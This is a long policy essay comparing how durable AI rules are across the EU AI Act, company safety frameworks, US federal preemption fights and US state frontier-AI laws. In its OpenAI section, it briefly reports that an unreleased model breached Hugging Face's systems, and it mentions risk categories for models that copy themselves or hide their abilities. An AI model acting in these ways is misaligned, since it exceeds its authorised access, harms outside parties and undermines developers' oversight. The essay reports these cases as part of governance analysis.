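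That phrase could justify a change in either direction. Suppose that each year better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. A model that took 10^25 calculations to train in 2024 could be matched in 2026 with 2.5 × 10^24, and the Commission would have to lower the threshold to that figure to keep covering equally capable models. But if the largest training runs had also grown tenfold, and the aim were to single out the most advanced models of the day, the Commission could raise the threshold to 10^26.

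Raising the threshold would release providers whose models fell between the old and new figures, unless the Commission designated those models individually, which the Act also allows. By the test used earlier, the rule would not have lasted, even though only one digit of its text would have changed.

The Act protects the list of high-risk uses better than it protects the threshold. The Commission may remove a use from that list only if the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. Article 51 sets no such condition for changing the threshold.

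### Implementing acts, standards and the Code of Practice

Implementing acts set uniform details for applying a law. A committee of national officials votes on the Commission's draft, and a qualified majority against the draft blocks it. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can normally adopt the draft, but for some subjects, including health and safety, it must first take the draft to an appeal committee. Parliament can object only that the draft exceeds the powers the law gives the Commission, and the Commission may keep the draft anyway.

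Under the AI Act, the Commission could use implementing acts to write common specifications where standards were missing. It could also impose common rules on model providers if it judged their code of practice inadequate. The risk of binding rules gives companies a reason to agree on a serious code.

Harmonised standards have more veto players. National standards bodies vote on them, and the Commission then decides whether to publish the reference that gives them legal effect. Company engineers do much of the drafting, so the firms that must follow a standard help decide how demanding it is. EPRS reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards on general-purpose models.

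Those models have the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Providers may use it to show that they meet their duties. EPRS notes that the Code, unlike a harmonised standard, does not bring a presumption of compliance, so the Commission goes too far in describing the two as comparable. The Commission can still find that a company that follows the Code has broken the law, and companies that have not signed it can show compliance in other ways.

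The Act requires risk reduction, and the safety chapter of the Code requires each signatory with a systemic-risk model to write its own safety framework, including the levels of risk it will accept. Because each company chooses much of what goes into its framework, it can loosen its own limits without anyone amending the Act or the Code, although the Commission may then judge the new limits inadequate.

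### Guidelines and enforcement

Commission guidelines do not bind courts, but companies plan around them because the Commission also enforces the rules on models. Its July 2025 guidelines use 10^23 calculations in training as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. They also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. The Commission could double either figure without a vote in Parliament or the Council. It has even more freedom in choosing which cases to pursue, because neither body can order it to open one.

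### Evidence from environmental policy

The best evidence that such changes happen comes from *Many faces of dismantling* (Pollex and Lenschow, 2019), a study of two EU environmental policies. The ecolabel is a voluntary mark for greener products, and ecodesign sets minimum environmental requirements for products. In both, the legislation leaves the requirements for particular products to later measures. Pollex and Lenschow found that the Commission used its power over these measures to ease pressure on producers while it was prioritising economic growth after the financial crisis. The legislation itself stayed fairly stable. They call this "policy dismantling in disguise".

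Given this finding, Gravey and Jordan may have underestimated how often EU environmental rules are cut. They compared successive versions of the laws, so a law whose text stayed the same would count as unchanged even if the Commission had relaxed the measures under it.

Two policies are too few to show how common this is, and in both the Commission wanted looser rules. A Commission with other priorities could have used the same powers to tighten them. However, the AI Act has a similar structure, and the Commission implementing it has also made competitiveness a priority.

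### Executive orders

In the United States, a president can make some rules for AI without Congress. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required companies to report safety test results to the government for models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. President Donald Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

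In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a formal regulation to make the reporting regular. A later administration would have needed a longer procedure to repeal that regulation, but the department had not finalized the regulation when the presidency changed hands.

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, used survival analysis on executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. How long an order lasted depended on both its fixed characteristics and the political climate it later faced. Courts can also end an order, as Thrower notes in *Trump's executive orders can make change*.

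Most executive orders are never formally revoked, so they are more durable than the revocation of the AI order suggests. A new president gains little by revoking an order that has already taken full effect, such as one that transferred public land. The AI order was more vulnerable because it imposed a continuing reporting duty and the other party had won the White House.

### What Anthropic changed

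A company can change its safety framework with even less agreement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes and the board approved them. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, but did not need its consent.

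In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with its core commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That version also narrowed a security standard. According to Anthropic's log of revisions (2026), the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state, whereas the previous version had excluded only insiders who were both. Anthropic called the revision minor. It first applied the standard to a model that same month, just after narrowing it, much as the EU narrowed its high-risk duties just before they applied.

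The larger change came in February 2026. The old policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place if a model passed a certain level of capability. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Many of its plans became public goals that it described as nonbinding and would grade itself on. In return, it promised to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

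Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping the old structure. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and a company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic could have kept the structure by defining those safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, but the first doesn't show the durability of the original promise, which lost much of its force before the hardest thresholds were clearly reached.

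A company that can loosen its own rules in a day can tighten them just as quickly. Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy by July 2026. One added a check on the company by giving the Trust the power to ask for outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Another made explicit that Anthropic could pause development even when the policy did not require it. On 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

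### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under the new version, it could release "high-risk" models with appropriate safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical-risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. A competitor's release can therefore loosen the rule without OpenAI revising it.

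OpenAI also stopped evaluating models specifically for persuasion. Its recent models had already reached medium risk on that measure, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The company moved persuasion to its terms of service and added categories for models that might copy themselves or hide their abilities. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic who compared the two versions praised the clearer structure and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but thought the sections on safeguards were too vague about the required level of assurance to be much of a commitment.

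In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice. It includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, a category similar to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped from its own framework thirteen months earlier. OpenAI had been free to drop persuasion, but the EU's Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and this led the company to cover a very similar risk again.

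OpenAI then tightened its practices before updating its written rules. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the company described a two-week pause in part of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of that type remained on hold and that it now required closer monitoring. The company promised to revise its Preparedness Framework accordingly. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for the new practices as work in progress. Until the company puts such practices in writing, outsiders have little basis for holding it to them.

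### Does delegation make a rule less durable?

The case against delegation is that fewer people have to agree to a change to a delegated rule, and fewer notice it. Pollex and Lenschow's findings, the revoked executive order and the rewritten company policies all support this argument.

Defenders of delegation reply that a rule nobody can update goes out of date and is then more likely to be repealed. If officials can correct the details, lawmakers have less reason to reopen the law and put its other provisions at risk.

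The omnibus gives this reply some support. The Commission could not move the high-risk dates by itself. If it could have postponed them by delegated act, it would have had a weaker case for reopening the Act, and the original rules on literacy and machinery might have survived. The ban on nudifier tools would probably have come later.

But the Commission could also have postponed the duties repeatedly. Parliament would have needed 361 votes to stop each delay, and only 57 members voted against the omnibus.

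The duties on models and the high-risk duties both depended on documents written outside the legislature, so delegation cannot explain why the duties on models did better. Flexibility helps only if somebody uses it before the rule starts to look unworkable. The drafters of the Code used it in time, but the standards bodies did not.

The company frameworks are evidence against the stronger form of the reply. Anthropic designed its policy to change as models improved and revised it several times, but its central commitment did not last. OpenAI's restored risk category suggests that delegation is safer when someone other than the person updating the rule sets a minimum. The AI Act sets a minimum for removals from the high-risk list, but for the computing threshold it relies on the Commission's judgement and on Parliament or the Council being able to assemble a large majority within six months.

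## The United States: many veto points and two levels of law

In the United States, a federal law can override a state AI law even if the state law took effect on time and was never amended. Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws and failed both times. Congress has also not passed general safety duties for developers of the most capable models, so the main American rules for these developers come from California, New York and Illinois.

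### How a bill gets through Congress

A bill first goes to a committee of the House or the Senate, and most never leave it, because the chair decides which ones to take up. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control what reaches a vote, and a simple majority can then pass it. In the Senate, a minority can filibuster most bills, prolonging debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

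Unpassed bills also die at the end of each two-year Congress, so their supporters have to start again. Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in September 2026 (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The Senate passed a bill in January that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, but the House had not passed it by June (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026).

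Krehbiel applied the gridlock model to these obstacles in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). Suppose the senators are numbered from 1, who wants the loosest AI rules, to 100, who wants the strictest, and each senator's ideal strictness equals their number. Because any change takes 60 votes, the pivot is senator 41 for tightening a rule and senator 60 for loosening it.

The president's veto widens the interval on one side. If the president wants a strictness of 10, tightening a rule takes 67 votes in the Senate, so the pivot for tightening moves to senator 34. If the president wants 90, loosening a rule takes 67 votes, so the pivot for loosening moves to senator 67.

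| President's position | Gridlock interval | A rule at 37 | A rule at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 41 to 60 | Senate can tighten it | Senate can loosen it |
| Wants 10 | 34 to 60 | Stands | Senate can loosen it |
| Wants 90 | 41 to 67 | Senate can tighten it | Stands |

A new president can therefore make a rule vulnerable even if no senator has changed position. Krehbiel's main conclusion was that gridlock can occur without divided government, because a party that controls the White House and both chambers rarely has 60 senators. Most laws that pass have broad support from both parties. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, passed the House by 409 votes to 2. Agreement in the EU on nudifier apps was similarly broad.

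The model places every senator on one line, but AI legislation raises at least two questions. Senators who agree on how strict the rules should be often disagree on whether the states or the federal government should make them.

### Bills that get round the obstacles

Congress can pass some tax and spending changes through budget reconciliation, a procedure that limits Senate debate and so prevents a filibuster, allowing a bill to pass with a simple majority. To limit what the majority can pass this way, the Byrd rule lets any senator object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or does so only incidentally. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes.

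The annual defence bill still needs 60 votes, but it can carry an AI clause that would fail on its own. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, and few members want to be blamed for stopping it. A senator who values the bill at 10 points and dislikes an AI clause by 4 would vote against the clause alone but for the two together. Leaders of the two chambers usually negotiate the final text, and each chamber then votes yes or no, as voters did on the school budgets that Romer and Rosenthal studied.

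### How federal law displaces state law

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can state in a statute which state laws it displaces. Courts can also find implied preemption, for instance when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. A federal rule can be a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or a floor, which lets them demand more but not less.

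A federal ceiling works like repeal for anyone who relies on a stricter state law, but the state's legislators and governor have no vote on it. The state law usually stays on the books and can apply again if Congress lifts the ceiling.

Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that the wording of a preemption clause determines how many laws it displaces. A clause covering state laws "relating to" AI would reach any law with a connection to AI, while one covering laws that "expressly" regulate AI would reach only those that name it. The bill Bullock examines falls between the two. It covers laws "specifically regulating" the development of a model, a phrase that no earlier preemption statute contains. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain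 meat because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only federal law may regulate. A state law on selling AI models could fail for the same reason if companies could obey it only by changing how they train the models.

### The moratorium in the budget bill

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and added no federal safety rules to replace them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against it, which would have been enough to defeat the bill in that form.

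The Senate then had to rewrite the clause to satisfy the Byrd rule, because a plain ban on state AI laws had no obvious effect on the federal budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. The parliamentarian, the official who advises the Senate on its rules, accepted that approach. The rewrite weakened the clause, because a state could now keep its AI laws by giving up the money.

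Several Republican senators still objected, and many Republican governors wanted to keep their states' laws. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and add exceptions, but she withdrew from the deal a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

That margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz also voted to remove the clause once it was clearly going to lose. Reconciliation needed only a simple majority, so the filibuster did not save the state laws. Republicans had 53 senators, so four defections were enough to defeat the clause if all Democrats opposed it. The chambers differed in agenda control, because House members had to accept or reject the whole bill, while senators could force a separate vote on one clause.

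### The defence bill and the executive order

House Republican leaders tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were seeking support for new wording, and the annual defence bill was the obvious place to put it. Including the clause there would have avoided a separate vote on it but required agreement from negotiators of both parties. The negotiators left it out in early December, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

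On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so the order relied on existing executive powers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), it directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, much as Cruz's clause would have done.

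The order did not deter the states much. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement that federal law already overrides state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency had no such authority. The statement would not settle the matter, because courts decide whether a federal law displaces a state one.

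### Trading federal safety rules for preemption

In June 2026, the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for federal laws on children's online safety, digital copies of people and age checks, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws* (Stan, 2026). Two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a different trade in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from regulating model development for three years and require developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits.

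A simplified example shows why a trade might pass when neither half could pass alone. Suppose 45 senators mainly want preemption, 45 mainly want federal safety duties, and 10 like both. The table shows how much a member of each group values each proposal, and senators vote for any proposal they value above 0.

| Proposal | 45 who want preemption | 45 who want safety duties | 10 who like both | Votes in favour |
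|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad preemption alone | 3 | −3 | 1 | 55 |
| Safety duties alone | −1 | 2 | 1 | 55 |
| Safety duties with broad preemption | 2 | −1 | 2 | 55 |
| Safety duties with narrow preemption | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 |

The first three proposals fail despite having a majority. The fourth passes because the second group loses only 1 point from narrow preemption, while the first group still gains 2. Real senators would hold out for better terms, and the president could veto the result.

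Bullock's objection to the draft fits the third row. He considers its safety framework the best in any federal bill so far, but thinks the draft would do more harm than good because its ban on state laws is too broad. For example, it would almost certainly displace Texas's prohibition on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting if they replaced only the state rules on the same subjects.

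Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction in July with the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the larger draft. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a safety framework. The largest of these developers would also have to pay licensed outside bodies to assess whether their precautions were good enough.

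The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Its summary names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, but the word "new" could be read to spare them. A court would probably have to decide whether the clause covers those laws.

The power to adjust the bill's thresholds also affects its durability. A new Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but the summary includes no power to lower them. The official could therefore only exempt developers, and lowering the computing threshold to keep up with better algorithms would take another act of Congress. The European Commission can move its computing threshold in either direction.

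On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to floor preemption, under which states could keep stricter laws. That would suit the states with frontier laws but remove most of what supporters of preemption want. It would also raise the question of whether a state law counts as stricter if it requires faster reporting than the federal law but sets lower fines.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), a commentary on the November elections, reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. It predicts that the patchwork of state AI laws will continue, but says a federal standard is possible. The new majority will choose the committee chairs, so Republicans will no longer be able to pass preemption through reconciliation alone. Democrats will still need Republican votes to end a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to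 make a law. The FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

### Colorado: a law that never applied

Colorado's experience shows that a state law can fail without any action by Congress. In May 2024 the state passed the first broad American law on AI. The law, due to take effect on 1 February 2026, required companies that develop or use AI for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing to guard against discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that the governor, Jared Polis, signed it "with reservations". According to The Colorado Sun (2026), Polis, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, promised almost immediately to revise it.

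Attempts to revise the law and, later, to postpone it failed in the regular session of 2025. Polis then used the governor's power to call a special session, mainly to close a $750 million budget gap, but he also asked lawmakers to deal with the AI law. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) describes five days of negotiations between Democrats, technology companies, consumer groups and unions. They reached a tentative deal on 24 August, but it collapsed the next day over how far developers and users of AI should be liable for discrimination. Rodriguez replaced the bill's contents with a delay of the law's start to 30 June 2026. The House approved it by 48 votes to 14, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025).

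As in the EU, the default outcome favoured the law's supporters, so consumer groups and unions had reason to refuse a weak compromise. But a delay was much easier to agree on than a rewrite, and it removed the pressure on everyone, including the companies.

In October 2025 Polis set up a working group. Its proposal came out in mid-March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 1 May and passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and that the governor signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the old law was due to start.

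Colorado's new AI law is due to apply from 1 January 2027. It requires companies to tell people when AI helps to make an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and let them correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Developers must document their systems' purposes and limitations. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that many companies are exempt and that individuals cannot sue under the law. Rodriguez said "Everybody lost and everybody won", as quoted in Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026). Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the original law will never take effect. That law is the clearest failure of durability among those compared here, since its main anti-discrimination duties ended before any company had to meet them.

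The federal government also challenged the Colorado law in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on 24 April. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in results between groups. It did not claim that federal law preempted the Colorado law. On 27 April a judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request, according to LawFuel, so no court decided whether the law was valid.

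The lawsuit cannot explain the new law's content, because the working group had published its proposal three weeks earlier. The suit may have made holding out less attractive for the old law's defenders, although the legislature's 120-day session was ending in mid-May anyway. EPIC also points out that Polis had backed the federal moratorium. As a governor who could not get the law changed in his own state, he had an interest in Congress overriding it.

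### California, New York and Illinois

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate the most capable AI models. The bill would have required their developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and the Assembly had passed the bill with fewer votes than that.

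Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drafted a narrower bill that drew on their report. Newsom signed it as SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on schedule in January 2026. The law has lasted so far partly because its requirements are light. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the law doesn't set the level of safety they must reach. Bullock notes that xAI complies with a bare outline of its practices.

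In New York, the governor got changes to the RAISE Act after the legislature had passed it but before it became law. The version passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. New York governors often do this, and the legislature passes the agreed changes the following year. The amended law drops the ban and is much closer to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

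Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Bullock worries that the companies choose and pay their auditors, and that the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. No official can therefore quietly loosen the audit requirements, but tightening them will probably require a new law.

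| Law | What happened between passage and application | Position in December 2026 | Who could reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, AI Act of 2024 | Lawmakers postponed it, then replaced it | Never applied; the replacement starts in January 2027 | Legislature and governor, who can call a special session |
| California, SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it | Not law | Lawmakers would need a new bill |
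| California, SB 53 | No change | Applies since January 2026 | Legislature and governor |
| New York, RAISE Act | Governor obtained weaker duties and lower fines | Starts in January 2027 | Legislature and governor |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No change so far | Starts in January 2027; audits in 2028 | Legislature and governor |

A simple majority in both houses and the governor's signature are enough to change any of the current state laws. Overriding a veto takes three-fifths of each house in Illinois and two-thirds in the other states. Congress could displace all of these laws with one statute. Because of term limits, California and Colorado will have new governors in January 2027, so California's SB 53 will soon depend on a governor who did not negotiate it.

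Democrats held the governorship and both houses in all four states when these laws passed, but Newsom, Hochul and Polis all wanted less demanding rules than their own party's legislators had passed. A shared party is therefore not enough reason to apply Tsebelis's absorption rule here.

The main difference was when the governor's objections were addressed. Wiener took account of them before SB 53 passed, and Hochul settled hers before signing. Polis signed with reservations and left the bargaining for later, which invited efforts to reopen the law. Companies were therefore supposed to prepare for a text that its main backers never expected to keep.

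The laws also differ in whom they regulate. Colorado's law covered thousands of ordinary employers, lenders and landlords, while the frontier laws cover a handful of developers, most of which already had safety policies. The Colorado law might therefore have failed even with an earlier bargain. The EU's rules are divided in the same way.

### Gridlock protects the states and blocks a federal law

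The veto-player argument predicts that Congress will rarely override state AI laws, and so far it has not. The evidence for the filibuster's role is weaker than that record suggests. In 2025 the moratorium failed on the one route where the filibuster did not apply, because too many Republicans disliked it. In the defence bill, the need for support from both parties probably mattered. The filibuster also hindered the moratorium indirectly by pushing its supporters towards unusual bills, whose rules and negotiators created new obstacles.

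The same obstacles have kept Congress from passing general safety duties for frontier developers. State laws were supposed to be a start, and Bullock expects stricter ones to become possible as the risks grow. If Congress passed a weak federal rule with a ceiling on state laws, gridlock would make that ceiling hard to remove, and neither level could easily tighten the rules. A three-year limit on preemption reduces this danger because the states would regain their powers if Congress let the preemption expire. Supporters of renewing the ceiling would need 60 senators and would have to offer something for their votes.

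The federal government can also intervene in AI during legislative gridlock. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The department had no statute written for such a case. Tsebelis expected officials to have this kind of extra discretion when legislatures are deadlocked.

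The FRONTIER Act would replace such improvised action with a defined power for the Commerce Department to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and officials could renew an order only with new findings. According to the summary, this would be the only federal route for restricting a model on those grounds. The limits would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but a safety restriction would lapse unless officials acted again.

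Must-pass bills remain a possible way to enact AI measures. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that in September 2026 some senators tried to use the next defence bill to pass an antitrust exemption, which was unrelated to preemption. A must-pass bill could also carry a renewed preemption clause or a safety rule that cannot win 60 votes by itself.

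## Designing frontier-AI commitments that last

When the Commission reopened the AI Act, the duties on general-purpose models already applied, companies had a code of practice to follow, and the Commission was the supervisor. Lawmakers can deliberately create such conditions when they write new commitments for the most capable models. But each condition has drawbacks, and some also make mistakes harder to correct.

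### What research on lasting policies has found

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows six American reforms after their enactment, including airline deregulation, the 1986 tax reform and a 1990s overhaul of government purchasing. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, points out that these reforms served the general public and had no powerful interest groups behind them. They lasted best when they changed institutions. Kelman led the purchasing reform, so he is not a neutral reviewer, but the cases support the point. Congress abolished the board that had controlled air fares, so airlines that wanted protection from competition had nowhere to apply. The tax reform closed loopholes but left in place the committees that wrote them, and Congress soon began adding new ones.

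"Policy feedback" is political scientists' term for the effect a policy has on the politics that later decide its fate. President Lyndon Johnson relied on it when he launched Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, he was confident that they would mobilise to protect their new benefits. A Scholars Strategy Network (2015) brief on climate policy argues that the most durable reforms reshape politics in ways that preserve their principles, partly by undercutting support for their opponents, rather than staying "frozen in place".

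AI safety duties have no group of beneficiaries like Medicare's patients to defend them. EU climate policy has the same problem, so it is a closer comparison. In *Durable by Design*, Jordan and Moore (2020) studied EU rules on biofuels, the emissions trading system, a voluntary agreement with carmakers on carbon dioxide, and the regulation that replaced that agreement. They traced each policy forward from its adoption to avoid studying only the ones that survived. They found that the most durable and effective policies locked in some features and left others flexible enough to adapt to events.

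Emissions trading shows how this can work. Power stations and factories must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. According to *Emissions Trading* (Jordan and Moore, 2020), large businesses became interested in the idea in the 1990s because it might be more politically acceptable than the Commission's plans. The Commission had wanted a carbon tax, which needed unanimity in the Council, whereas trading needed only a qualified majority. Trading began in 2005. Governments issued too many permits, and after the financial crisis the price fell below €5 a tonne.

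The system recovered partly because it tightens gradually by default. Since 2013 the total number of permits has fallen every year by a set percentage without a new vote, and a government that wanted to stop the decline would have had to win one. Lawmakers could still change the pace, and they raised the percentage in 2018 and again in 2023. They also created a reserve that takes surplus permits off the market by formula.

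Some evidence goes against policy feedback, the idea that policies create their own support over time. *How long do policy changes matter*, which examined referendums, found no sign of this effect. Its data fit a simpler explanation, that people stop thinking about a question once the vote is over. If that is right, a few years without renewed debate may do more to keep a safety rule in place than a group of defenders would.

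### Start dates, compliance tools and fallbacks

An early start date gives a rule those quiet years, and it means that companies have already paid to comply when someone proposes a change. The omnibus did not suspend or defer any duty that already applied, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Similarly, in climate policy, negotiators agreed in December 2025 to postpone a second emissions trading system, for heating and road fuels, from 2027 to 2028, while the twenty-year-old system for power stations kept running.

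A rule that applies early usually has to impose a lighter duty, because few companies can meet a demanding one within months. Early application also doesn't protect a rule that the Commission targets directly, as it did with AI literacy.

Companies also need to know how to comply before a duty begins, as the late high-risk standards showed. If a duty starts only when the compliance tool exists, whoever writes the tool can delay the duty. A fixed date prevents this, but if the tool is late, companies must comply without it.

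A fallback that takes effect when an agency misses a deadline deals with both problems. In 1984 the US Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste by fixed dates. If the agency missed a date, companies could no longer bury the untreated waste. This gave the waste industry a strong reason to want the standards finished, and the agency largely met its deadlines.

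Companies faced a similar threat from the AI Act's August 2026 deadline, but lawmakers moved it. A severe fallback works only if lawmakers are unwilling or unable to cancel it. A milder one might have lasted longer. For example, each provider could have followed its own written method and sent it to the authority until the standard appeared. Neither Parliament nor the Council would then have feared a failure of the talks, so neither could have used the deadline to extract exemptions. However, companies may come to prefer a mild fallback and lose interest in a stricter standard.

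### Where a duty sits and who can change it

A safety duty is more likely to last when it has its own chapter, definitions and dates. If it shares them with a disputed part of the law, an amendment to that part can change the duty too, even if nobody intended it. A separate law offers more protection, because a Commission proposal to amend one law doesn't put the other up for a vote.

Putting a duty in a separate bill also has drawbacks, because its supporters have nothing else in the bill to trade for it. The European Parliament won binding rules for AI models in a negotiation that also covered policing, where governments got much of what they wanted. The AI Liability Directive was a separate proposal, so the Commission could withdraw it without putting any other AI rule at risk.

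Drafters can also make it easier to tighten a rule than to loosen it. In the earlier example of a delegated act, the Commission could move a rule at 60 anywhere between 40 and 80. If the law allowed only tightening, the Commission could still raise the rule to almost 80, but lowering it would take a new law, which needs five votes.

American law lets the Energy Department raise a minimum efficiency standard for household appliances but not lower it. In its last days, the Clinton administration set a strict standard for air conditioners, which the Bush administration replaced with a weaker one in 2002. A federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the change was illegal. The protection covers only decisions by officials, however, and in 2025 Congress cancelled several appliance rules using a procedure that prevents a filibuster.

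The AI Act gives similar protection to its high-risk list but not to its computing threshold. The FRONTIER Act's power over thresholds works in the opposite direction. Officials who know they can't reverse a mistake may also be reluctant to set a strict standard.

### Who will defend the rule

A supervisory body can make up for the missing group of beneficiaries. Its staff know what the rule prevents, depend on it for their work, and collect the evidence that lawmakers will ask for when someone proposes a cut. But a body with no protected income can lose its staff in any budget. The EU already charges the largest online platforms an annual fee for their supervision under its Digital Services Act, and lawmakers could similarly charge developers of frontier models.

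Britain has set up a supervisor without a dedicated AI law for it to enforce. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Britain's AI Security Institute can offer companies independent evaluations, but a later government could end that offer without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

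A body with a stake in a rule may defend it after it has stopped being useful. Fees can also make a supervisor dependent on a few large companies, and it loses a company's fee when that company leaves the market.

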